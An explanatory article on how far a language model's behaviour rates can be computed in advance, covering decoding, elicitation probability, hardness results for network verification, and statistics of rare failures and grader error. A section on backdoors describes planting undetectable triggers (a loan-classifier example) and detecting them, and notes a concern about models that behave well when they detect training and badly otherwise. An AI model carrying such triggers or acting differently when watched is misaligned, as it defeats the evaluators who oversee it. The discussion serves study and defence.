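# Computing an AI model's behaviour before observing it: what theory, sampling and probing can establish

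## What it means to compute a model's behaviour in advance

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most such programs choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Developers and regulators want to know how often a model will, for example, refuse a request or explain how to make a poison. They usually find out by asking the model many questions and counting, but this only works after the behaviour has occurred. A figure available beforehand would be much more useful for an answer that appears once in ten million conversations, or that does serious harm the first time.

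There is reason to think such a figure could exist. A trained model consists of its weights, a large collection of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay the same while the model is in use. The weights and the rule for choosing words together determine how likely the model is to give any answer to any prompt. (The prompt is all the text the model receives, including earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions from the company that runs the service.) These likelihoods are facts about the model even before anyone has seen an answer. Whether anyone can work them out depends on which likelihood is wanted, how much computation is available, and which event the result must come before.

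### From weights to a sampled answer

Models read and write text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and an unusual word is usually several. A model's vocabulary is its complete list of tokens. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as on the order of 10,000. The small research models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have vocabularies of 48,262 tokens. The arithmetic below uses 50,000 as a round number.

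A forward pass is one run of the network over a text. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers and transforms these lists through a series of layers, using the weights at every step. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Finally, the network gives each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that are all above zero and add up to one. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" will have a high probability and the token for "jazz" a tiny one.

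Up to this point, the same text and weights give the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit. One complete answer sampled from the model is called a rollout.

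Operators can change the probabilities before each draw. The most common control is the temperature, a number by which the software divides all the logits. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds in favour of the first token rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the second comes up about 1.2% of the time. At temperature 2, the odds fall to 3:1, and the second comes up 25% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so gives the same answer every time. Another control is top-k decoding, which discards all but the k most likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.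 Such settings together make up the decoding rule.

### Behaviours, graders and rates

From here on, a "behaviour" is a property that an answer either has or lacks according to a fixed test, such as "refuses the request" or "contains usable instructions for making chlorine gas". The grader is whatever applies the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide to testing, distinguishes between code, AI models and humans as graders. Code is fast and repeatable but can reject a valid answer that is worded unexpectedly. AI models can handle free text but may give different verdicts on the same answer. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive.

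Write P(y | x) for the probability that the model, under its decoding rule, gives answer y to prompt x. Let B(x, y) equal 1 if the grader finds the behaviour in that answer and 0 if it does not. The elicitation probability of the prompt is then

e(x) = Σ P(y | x) · B(x, y), with the sum running over every possible answer y.

A prompt's elicitation probability for a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that show that behaviour. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which points out that a single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred, whereas the probability behind it is continuous. If a prompt draws a refusal 999 times in 1,000, most small tests will show only refusals, but its elicitation probability for a non-refusal is 0.001.

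The behaviour rate averages this quantity over prompts. Let D be the input distribution, meaning the prompts a model receives together with how often each occurs, so that D(x) is the share of prompt x. Then

r = Σ D(x) · e(x), with the sum running over every prompt x.

Doing the same for several behaviours at once gives a behaviour distribution, for one prompt or for the whole of D.

Both quantities are defined only once the decoding rule and the grader are fixed, and the rate also requires an input distribution. For example, the same model can have an elicitation probability of 0.1 on a prompt at temperature 1 and exactly 0 on that prompt under greedy decoding. Wu and Hilton use temperature zero throughout, so every e(x) is either 0 or 1, and the only uncertainty is which prompt is drawn from D. The rate over D can still be any number between 0 and 1.

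The result depends just as much on the grader. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge that scores harmfulness in five steps from 0 to 1, and counts an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would add every answer that scored 0.5, so the elicitation probability could only stay the same or rise. A precise grader can also test for the wrong thing. Anthropic describes a flight-booking exercise in which one of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and failed the exercise as written. Further analysis of the network would not fix this kind of error, because even a perfect calculation would reproduce the grader's mistakes.

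A model's refusal rate depends on the input distribution, even when its weights stay the same. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for weapon-making advice and 1% of questions about cooking. If one prompt in a thousand asks for weapon-making advice and the rest are about cooking, its refusal rate is about 1.1%. If half of them ask for weapon-making advice, the rate is 48%.

When a model acts as an agent, it calls tools, such as a search engine or a file system, and reads the results. Part of the text it responds to comes from those tools, and the weights determine only the model's own part of the transcript. For this reason, Anthropic treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and the surrounding software together. A behaviour rate for an agent therefore also requires a fixed environment.

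The two formulas also help to separate three questions that discussions of predictability tend to merge. The first is how a model typically behaves. This concerns rates of ordinary size under a known D, and a modest number of rollouts will often answer it. The second is how often a model produces rare outputs, which are so improbable that a feasible number of rollouts will usually contain none, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. The third is how a model behaves under conditions nobody has tested, which involves a different D. This change from the inputs measured to the inputs of interest is called a distribution shift, and a rate that is exactly right for the first set may be badly wrong for the second.

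### The exact probability of a chosen answer

P(y | x) is easy to compute for any given answer y. It is the product of the probabilities of each token in the answer, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) includes a final factor for the end-of-text marker. Without that factor, the product for "I refuse" would also count longer answers that begin the same way, such as "I refuse to believe it".

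Suppose a user asks for help in picking the lock on a neighbour's door, and consider the answer "I refuse". It consists of three tokens: "I", "refuse" and the end marker. With invented numbers, let "I" have a probability of 0.6 after the prompt, let "refuse" have 0.05 after "I", and let the end marker have 0.2 after "I refuse". Then

P("I refuse" | prompt) = 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.006.

This exact answer would appear about six times in a thousand rollouts. Someone who sampled ten answers would have a 94% chance of not seeing it, but the calculation gives its probability without any sampling.

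A single forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives all three factors, because a model of the usual kind computes the next token's probabilities at each position from only the text up to that point. This is called teacher forcing, because the software feeds in the chosen tokens instead of tokens the model generates. In practice, one adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities because this is more numerically stable, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains. The paper also shows how fast such products shrink, with an example in which 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

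The calculation also depends on the decoding rule, since the factors must be the token probabilities after any reshaping by that rule. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) applies the method with top-40 decoding, which gives an answer a probability of exactly zero if any of its tokens is outside the forty likeliest at that step. Greedy decoding is cruder, since it gives every answer a probability of either zero or one. Cooper and colleagues show what this can hide, using a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the start of the passage, the older open model Llama 1 13B has a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, of continuing it exactly under top-40 decoding. The greedy continuation differs slightly from the book, so checking only that output would miss the exact copy.

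### Why exact scores do not add up to a rate

A model can refuse in many ways besides "I refuse". Computing the elicitation probability of refusing exactly means adding up the probabilities of all of them, from a bare "No" to a page of apology, with every variation in wording and punctuation. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the answer is 100 tokens long, roughly a paragraph, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible answers, and scoring each one takes a forward pass. Re and colleagues call exact summation over all strings "generally infeasible" for this reason and use sampling instead.

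Even a narrowly defined behaviour can include a very large number of texts. Cooper and colleagues ask for the probability that a model reproduces a 50-token passage with at most two tokens changed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10^12 texts qualify. Most of them have almost no probability, so adding up only the likely ones can recover much of the total, but this requires a way to find them.

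Partial sums still bound the elicitation probability. Suppose the refusals scored so far have a combined probability of 0.036, and the scored answers that are not refusals have a combined probability of 0.10. The elicitation probability of refusing is then certain to lie between 0.036 and 0.90. This interval is too wide for most purposes, and it becomes narrow only once the scored answers cover most of the probability.

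If the grader looks only at the first token, as it might when a prompt demands a plain yes or no, one forward pass gives the elicitation probability exactly. Wu and Hilton study only single-token behaviours, but there are still too many inputs to check, with about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A researcher can also replace the behaviour with something easier to score. In part of their work, Jones and colleagues track the probability of one fixed sentence about a dangerous substance. They note that this takes a single forward pass but may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in some other form. Some of these sums can be computed exactly for certain simpler models of text, such as probabilistic grammars, because of their structure. For current neural networks, proofs discussed in the next section limit what any general method could do.

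So a person can have every weight, repeat every operation and inspect every activation, and still lack the number. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made a broader point about image classifiers and programs that play Go. They wrote that the weights and elementary operations completely describe such a network, yet nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They think we lack a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go. They suspect that a network with broad knowledge will be hard to describe briefly because the world it learned from is too.

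This is a conjecture, and it concerns explanation more than prediction. A behaviour rate is a single number, and we can sometimes calculate a number without a readable account of what produces it, as physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without following its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording distrust this comparison because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past states soon stop mattering, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. But they accept that a rough intermediate description might predict some things well, such as eye movements. Trained models are probably similar, in that we can calculate only some of their behaviour rates by such a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the definitions alone.

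### Three senses of "in advance"

The claim that behaviour can become computable before it becomes observable has a different content depending on the event that has not yet happened.

Computing a model's behaviour in advance can mean computing it before deployment. The developer can run the model on as many test prompts as the budget allows, but nobody has yet seen how it behaves with its users. Jones and colleagues use this sense when they propose to predict risks "before they actually manifest". The claim is then that results from, say, 1,000 test prompts are enough to calculate whether a behaviour that never occurred among them will occur among a million real ones. The calculation relies mostly on observations of the model, which it extrapolates to a larger number of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume in their formal set-up that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution,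 so the calculation only has to account for the larger number.

"In advance" can also mean before the model answers one particular prompt. The model may have answered thousands of other prompts, and may already have read this one, but it has not begun to write. The claim is that one can calculate e(x) from the text of the prompt or from the activations that arise as the model reads it. A common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some fact from activations. Exact scoring is a modest example, since it gave the figure of 0.006 for "I refuse" without a rollout. For a short and harmless reply, it is sensible to let the model answer. A forecast is more useful when the answer involves hours of work with tools, when it could do damage, or when measuring its frequency would take thousands of repetitions.

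In the most demanding sense, "in advance" means before any run of the model, apart from the runs that training itself requires. One may use only the weights and an exact description of D. Exact scoring does not qualify, because a forward pass over a particular text is a run even if nobody samples from it. The claim is that one can deduce the behaviour rate, or some other average over the outputs, by following what the layers do to the whole distribution of inputs at once instead of to one input at a time. The result would be a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. This would be a great advantage for rare outputs, because the method would not depend on an example turning up. The estimate would still be for D, and users whose prompts follow some other distribution could see a different rate.

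## What theory permits and rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. At first sight, this seems to prove that nobody can deduce a model's behaviour from its weights, and people who make that claim usually have this theorem in mind.

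The theorem builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints the word "poison". Given any program P, one could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "poison". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker exists.

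### Why a finite network is decidable

This argument applies only to programs that might run forever, and a language model answering a prompt always stops. A forward pass takes a fixed number of operations. The context window, which is the longest text the model can process, limits the prompt, and a length limit ends the answer. The computer also stores every number in a fixed number of bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of a million, there are about 10^4,700,000 possible texts. Because this number is finite, a computer could in principle score every answer to every prompt and calculate the exact behaviour rate.

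*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) is about whether any text makes a given transformer return the verdict 1. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models, and the paper studies a version that reads a text and returns a single verdict. If texts can have any length and the arithmetic is exact, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly for every network. It stays undecidable if the number of bits used for each number grows slowly with the length of the text. It becomes decidable with a cap on the length of the text, or with a fixed number of bits even if texts can have any length.

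Rice's theorem applies again once a model can write notes to a file, read them back and continue without limit. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs only a simple rule and unlimited paper. Fortnow (2026) points out in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that even a shallow network can carry out one step of such a machine. A model that writes down intermediate results and continues from them therefore acts like a Turing machine. It can also write a program and run it. No general method can decide whether a given system of this kind will ever delete a particular file.

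Whether an agent will delete the file becomes decidable if we set a deadline, such as its next thousand tool calls, and its tools can return only a finite number of possible replies. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every system. We don't need such a method to show that an agent won't delete the file if it has no permission to delete files and no way to obtain that permission.

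### Why finite can still mean infeasible

Nobody can check 10^4,700,000 texts, and a cleverer method probably cannot avoid most of the work in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considered networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. It proved that deciding whether any permitted input leads such a network to a specified output is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but a fast way of finding one would also solve thousands of other problems, in scheduling, routing and logic, for which nobody has a fast general method. "Fast" here means that the time grows like some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any of these problems, although nobody has proved it.

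The proof works by turning logical formulas into networks. Take three statements a, b and c, each of which is true (1) or false (0), and this formula:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or not c).

"Not a" becomes 1 − a. Each bracket becomes one ReLU, which yields 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 if none is:

y₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

y₂ = 1 − max(0, a + c − b − 1)

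y₃ = 1 − max(0, a + b + c − 2)

The network's output is y₁ + y₂ + y₃, which equals 3 exactly when the whole formula is true. For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, all three brackets give 1 and the output is 3. For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the second bracket gives 0 and the output is 2. So asking whether this network can output 3 is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

With three statements, one can try all eight inputs. With 300 statements there are about 10^90 inputs, yet the network still needs only one ReLU per bracket. A method that could quickly tell, for any network, whether some input triggers a given output would also quickly solve every formula of this type, and solving such formulas is an NP-complete problem.

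The original proof had gaps where inputs can be any number between 0 and 1. For example, the part of the network that should force every input close to 0 or 1 also accepts 0.5. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs the proof and shows that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The problem becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, because one can try every combination of active and inactive units.

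These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. In principle, 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations of active and inactive states, but the search could discard nearly all of them. The experiment is evidence that worst-case hardness need not apply to a given network, but these networks were tiny next to a modern language model, so it doesn't show that such proofs are practical for large ones.

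### Counting is harder than finding

Computing a behaviour rate requires knowing what share of all inputs trigger the behaviour, so finding one such input is not enough. In the example above, each bracket excludes one of the eight inputs, so the output is 3 for five of them. If all eight inputs are equally common, the behaviour rate is 5/8.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that this kind of counting is #P-complete. #P problems require counting solutions, whereas NP problems require only deciding whether one exists. An exact count shows whether there are any solutions, so counting is at least as hard as deciding, and computer scientists believe it is much harder. The proof uses the same translation from formulas to networks. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input that triggers the output, so counting those inputs would count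 the solutions.

Marzari and colleagues also give an exact method. It uses a verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains any that violate a safety property and any that respect it. If the region contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. On a small demonstration network, it found 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, or 87.7%. Its running time rises too steeply for it to handle even moderately large networks, so the paper offers an approximate method with probabilistic guarantees for those.

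Hardness of this kind matters mainly for rare outputs, because sampling can measure how often common ones occur. A random sample of 10,000 inputs is enough to estimate a rate to within about one percentage point, however complicated the network is. The theorems show that it is intractable in general to compute the exact rate, or to tell a rate of zero from a rate of one in 10^90.

The results for transformers are similar. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that the problem is NP-complete if the length of the text is capped and one measures the work against the cap itself. With fixed-width arithmetic and no cap, they found it at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. That class provably contains problems with no fast solution, so the absence of a fast general method in this case does not depend on an unproven belief.

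### What "computable" means for a learned distribution

Fortnow's paper may seem more encouraging. He models a trained system's output as a "P/poly-computable distribution" and argues that this is a reasonable abstraction of systems that predict one token at a time.

A distribution over texts of a given length is computable, in Fortnow's sense, if a fast algorithm can take any text and return the combined probability of that text and all the texts before it in dictionary order. Subtracting the total for the preceding text gives the probability of the text itself. Fortnow proves that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is a fast algorithm for the probability of each next symbol given the earlier ones, which a forward pass supplies.

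The "/poly" means that the algorithm may use a limited amount of extra information, called advice, that it doesn't have to compute. A model's weights serve as this advice. Training may take months, but running the trained model takes seconds or minutes. Fortnow notes that a leading model has about a trillion weights and a context window of about a million tokens, so the amount of advice is roughly the square of the input length.

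"Computable" therefore describes the probability of a chosen answer, or of all answers that begin with certain words. It does not extend to the probability of a behaviour, because the answers that show a behaviour may not share opening words. Suppose a model writes 300 random zeros and ones, and the grader checks whether the digits solve a particular logical formula. The distribution is easy to compute, since every answer has probability 2^−300, and grading one answer is quick. But the elicitation probability is the number of solutions divided by 2^300, and finding that number is #P-complete in general.

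Fortnow also distinguishes computable distributions from sampleable ones, which a fast program can draw from. Every computable distribution is sampleable, but some sampleable distributions are not computable if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to undo). The distinction matters for models that write out reasoning before they answer. The probability of a complete transcript, reasoning included, is a simple product, but the probability of the final answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. An answer may therefore be easy to sample even when its probability is infeasible to compute.

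### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Someone may also hide a behaviour on purpose. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and normally on almost everything else. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can deliver a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find. For certain simple kinds of network, this holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. For classifiers in general, the proof covers inspectors who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The proofs assume, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

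Their example is a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside firm. The firm can build in a trigger, a tiny change to an application that guarantees approval, and sell it to applicants. The bank can still accurately measure the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, because the trigger almost never occurs among them. But that estimate doesn't apply to the firm's customers, whose applications follow a different distribution.

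In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the defender the easier task of recognising the trigger when it arrives. An attacker starts with a normal function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces an altered function that differs from the normal one on the trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which case it is.

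If the defender has unlimited computing power, success depends on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Detection is almost certain if and only if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, which will probably include none of the altered ones, and uses it to predict the answer for the incoming input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

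Under realistic limits on computation, this still works for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. It fails for the class of all moderate-size circuits, again under cryptographic assumptions, because that class is rich enough to allow obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence for decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes/no questions. It requires no learning and just counts the questions on the path that the input takes. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 questions or more, so an input that does is suspicious. The method judges an input by how the tree reached its answer, without running the tree on any other input.

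In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this work took place, gives a personal account of how ARC hopes to get around the cryptographic limit. He accepts that analysing a model's finished weights "would be hopeless in the worst case" if someone had obfuscated them. He proposes watching the training process and recording each new structure as it enters the weights, then giving this record as advice to a method that estimates how often the model misbehaves. The impossibility proof by Christiano and colleagues gives a reason to expect that this could help, because in it a defender who knew a secret used to build the altered function could easily detect the trigger.

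Only people with access to the training can use this remedy. A regulator or customer who receives finished weights would have to rely on someone else's record. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer followed an agreed procedure, including an honest choice of random numbers, but note that producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also see no easy way to extend the proofs to trainers who contribute expertise as well as computing power.

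### What the theorems leave open about ordinary training

These proofs show that hard cases exist within a broad class of networks, but ordinary training may rarely or never produce them. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, and they note that researchers are still studying how to reverse engineer such networks. In practice, they worry about a model that behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. This resembles a backdoor, but nobody picks its trigger at random, so their guarantees do not carry over directly.

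Prompts can also create hard cases. A user could give a model with a code interpreter a large logical formula and tell it to refuse the next request only if the formula has a solution. If the model can solve the formula and follows the instruction, predicting whether it will refuse is as hard as solving the formula. Such prompts make it hard to guarantee behaviour across all prompts, but they are rare in ordinary conversations and hardly affect behaviour rates there.

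Whether there is a good shortcut for predicting rare behaviours of trained networks therefore remains an empirical and mathematical question. ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that one can estimate the average output of a typical random network from its weights at least as efficiently as by sampling. It does not settle the question, because trained weights are far from random. ARC hopes that any surprising behaviour has a structural cause, and that describing this structure would make the trained network as easy to analyse as a typical random one. The researcher says ARC does not yet have a non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and he would take continued failure to find one as a serious warning.

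## What repeated sampling can establish

Any shortcut for predicting behaviour has to do better than sampling, which works for every network because it uses only the network's answers. The number of answers, the choice of prompts and the accuracy of the grader limit what sampling can establish.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from the input distribution D, samples one answer to each, and finds the behaviour in k of them. Every trial has the same chance r of showing the behaviour, even if elicitation probabilities differ widely between prompts, because r is their average over D. The count then follows the binomial distribution, and the natural estimate of r is r̂ = k/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

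SE = √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n).

With 30 failures in 1,000 answers, the estimated failure rate is 3%, with a standard error of 0.54 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.9% to 4.1%. If the tester repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

This formula is unreliable when the count is small. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found three safety failures among 90 cases from Claude. The formula would give an interval from −0.4% to 7.0%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, is 0.69% to 9.43%. Its lower end is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of three or more failures in 90 cases, and its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5%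 chance of three or fewer.

Small counts also make comparisons weak. In the same study, 6 of 72 cases failed under one set-up and 1 of 72 failed under another. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the two set-ups could be equally safe even though one failed six times as often in the sample.

### When the count is zero

When a failure is rare, sampling usually finds no instances of it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 rollouts per model typically return none. The estimated failure rate k/n and its standard error are then both zero, which would wrongly suggest that the rate is known exactly.

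A useful bound is still available. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − r)^n. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of n trials puts the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The bound is one-sided. An exact two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n.)

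A thousand answers without a failure allow a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, a billion answers would include three million failures. The test cannot distinguish this from no failures at all.

To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester needs three million answers without a failure. Measuring a rate that low takes many more, because the relative error of a count is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures. A standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100 million answers at that rate. Forecasting failures over more trials than were run requires an extra assumption about how elicitation probabilities vary across prompts, as in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

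### Ten prompts or a thousand

All of this assumes independent trials. Testers often sample the same prompt repeatedly, and those answers are not independent draws from D. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of a test score into two parts. One comes from the choice of prompts, since some prompts are much more likely than others to draw a failure. The other comes from chance in the answers to a given prompt. With m prompts and K rollouts of each, the standard error satisfies

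SE² = (V_prompts + V_rollouts/K)/m.

V_prompts is the variance of the elicitation probability e(x) across the input distribution, and V_rollouts is the average of e(x)(1 − e(x)). More rollouts per prompt shrink only the V_rollouts term.

A model that fails half the time on 20% of prompts and never on the rest has a behaviour rate of 10%, a V_prompts of 0.04 and a V_rollouts of 0.05.

| Prompts | Rollouts of each | Total rollouts | Standard error (percentage points) |
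|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6.3 |

A thousand rollouts spread across ten prompts give about as much information as single answers to 22 prompts, and running ten times as many rollouts on the same ten prompts barely helps. A tester who treated the thousand answers as independent would report a standard error of about one percentage point, when the true standard error is above six points.

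The mistake can be worse when there are no failures. There is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that this model never fails on any of the ten prompts. All thousand answers would then pass, and applying the rule of three to them would wrongly put the failure rate below 0.3%, when it is 10%. The ten prompts support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 26% of prompts in D can cause failures.

Prompts can also resemble each other. Some reading tests include several questions about one passage, and the multilingual mathematics test MGSM has each question in many languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of related questions whose scores rise or fall together. If the scores within a group always agree, the group counts as one observation. With results from Anthropic models, clustered errors were 3.05 times as large as simple ones on the reading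 test DROP and 1.88 times as large on MGSM. The library *evalci* (2026) also treats repeated answers to one prompt as a cluster.

Repeated rollouts are the right design for questions about a particular prompt. They also show how failures are spread across prompts. A 10% failure rate could mean that one prompt in ten always fails, or that every prompt fails one time in ten. In the second case, any user who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one failure. The same arithmetic applies when researchers restart a model partway through its written reasoning.

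Miller also advises using the first token's exact probability instead of a sampled answer when that token settles the verdict, which removes V_rollouts. Miller warns against lowering the temperature for the same purpose. Suppose the probability of a correct true-or-false answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples V_prompts from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average.

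### How often a safety verdict changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) shows that a single answer can be a misleading guide to how a model handles a harmful request. The study gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five random seeds. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. With the temperature fixed at 1, the label varied across the five answers for 12% to 24% of the requests.

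Even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), 5% to 12% of requests showed changes. Larsen attributes these partly to tiny numerical differences in the hardware, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and partly to the judge. For one model, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature zero.

The instability varied widely by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests. A test with few copyright requests would therefore give quite different results from one with many, so Larsen's finding supports using many prompts as well as repeated rollouts.

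The share of requests whose label changes between repeated answers is a poor substitute for a failure rate because it grows with the number of answers. A request with a 5% chance of compliance shows both outcomes in 23% of five-answer tests and 64% of twenty-answer tests. The measure also misses requests that the model always complies with, which are the most dangerous kind, because their labels never change.

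Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimated failure rates directly. Several models answered about 90 safety prompts, first three times each at temperature zero and then more times at temperatures up to 0.8. Models with similar scores on the short test had substantially different failure rates on the longer one. Part of this difference comes from the change in temperature, and gibberish also counted as failure. Broadwater adds that answers from a live service may be correlated, for instance through shared faults, which would make the usual intervals for the failure rates too narrow.

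When failures are rare, short tests usually underestimate the failure rate. Most show no failures, while the few that do greatly overstate the rate, so the estimates are correct only on average.

### Errors by the grader

Suppose a grader correctly flags a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers. The rate it reports will on average be

reported rate = s · r + f · (1 − r).

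*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation for AI judges, in slightly different notation. When r is tiny, the second term dominates, and the reported rate cannot fall much below f.

If a model shows a behaviour in one in a million answers on average, even a grader that catches every case can fail to reveal it. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers will flag about 1,001 of this model's answers in a million, of which one is real. It would flag about 1,000 for a model that never shows the behaviour. These counts typically vary by about 32 in either direction by chance, so they can't distinguish the two models.

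One can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

r = (reported rate − f)/(s − f).

This requires knowing f very precisely. Lee and colleagues estimate both error rates from answers that people have also labelled, and they include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. In the example, the estimate of f would have to be accurate to about one in a million just for its error to be as small as the rate being measured. By the binomial formula, that takes a billion harmless answers with human labels, and anyone able to collect that many would not need the automatic grader.

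Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses an AI judge to decide whether points from different peer reviews are similar. The judge was wrong on three of 94 dissimilar pairs, so f is about 3.2%, and the study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate is below that figure. With only three errors, the exact interval for f runs from about 0.7% to 9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small. If a judge flags 60% of real failures and 40% of harmless answers, dividing by s − f multiplies any error in the reported rate by five.

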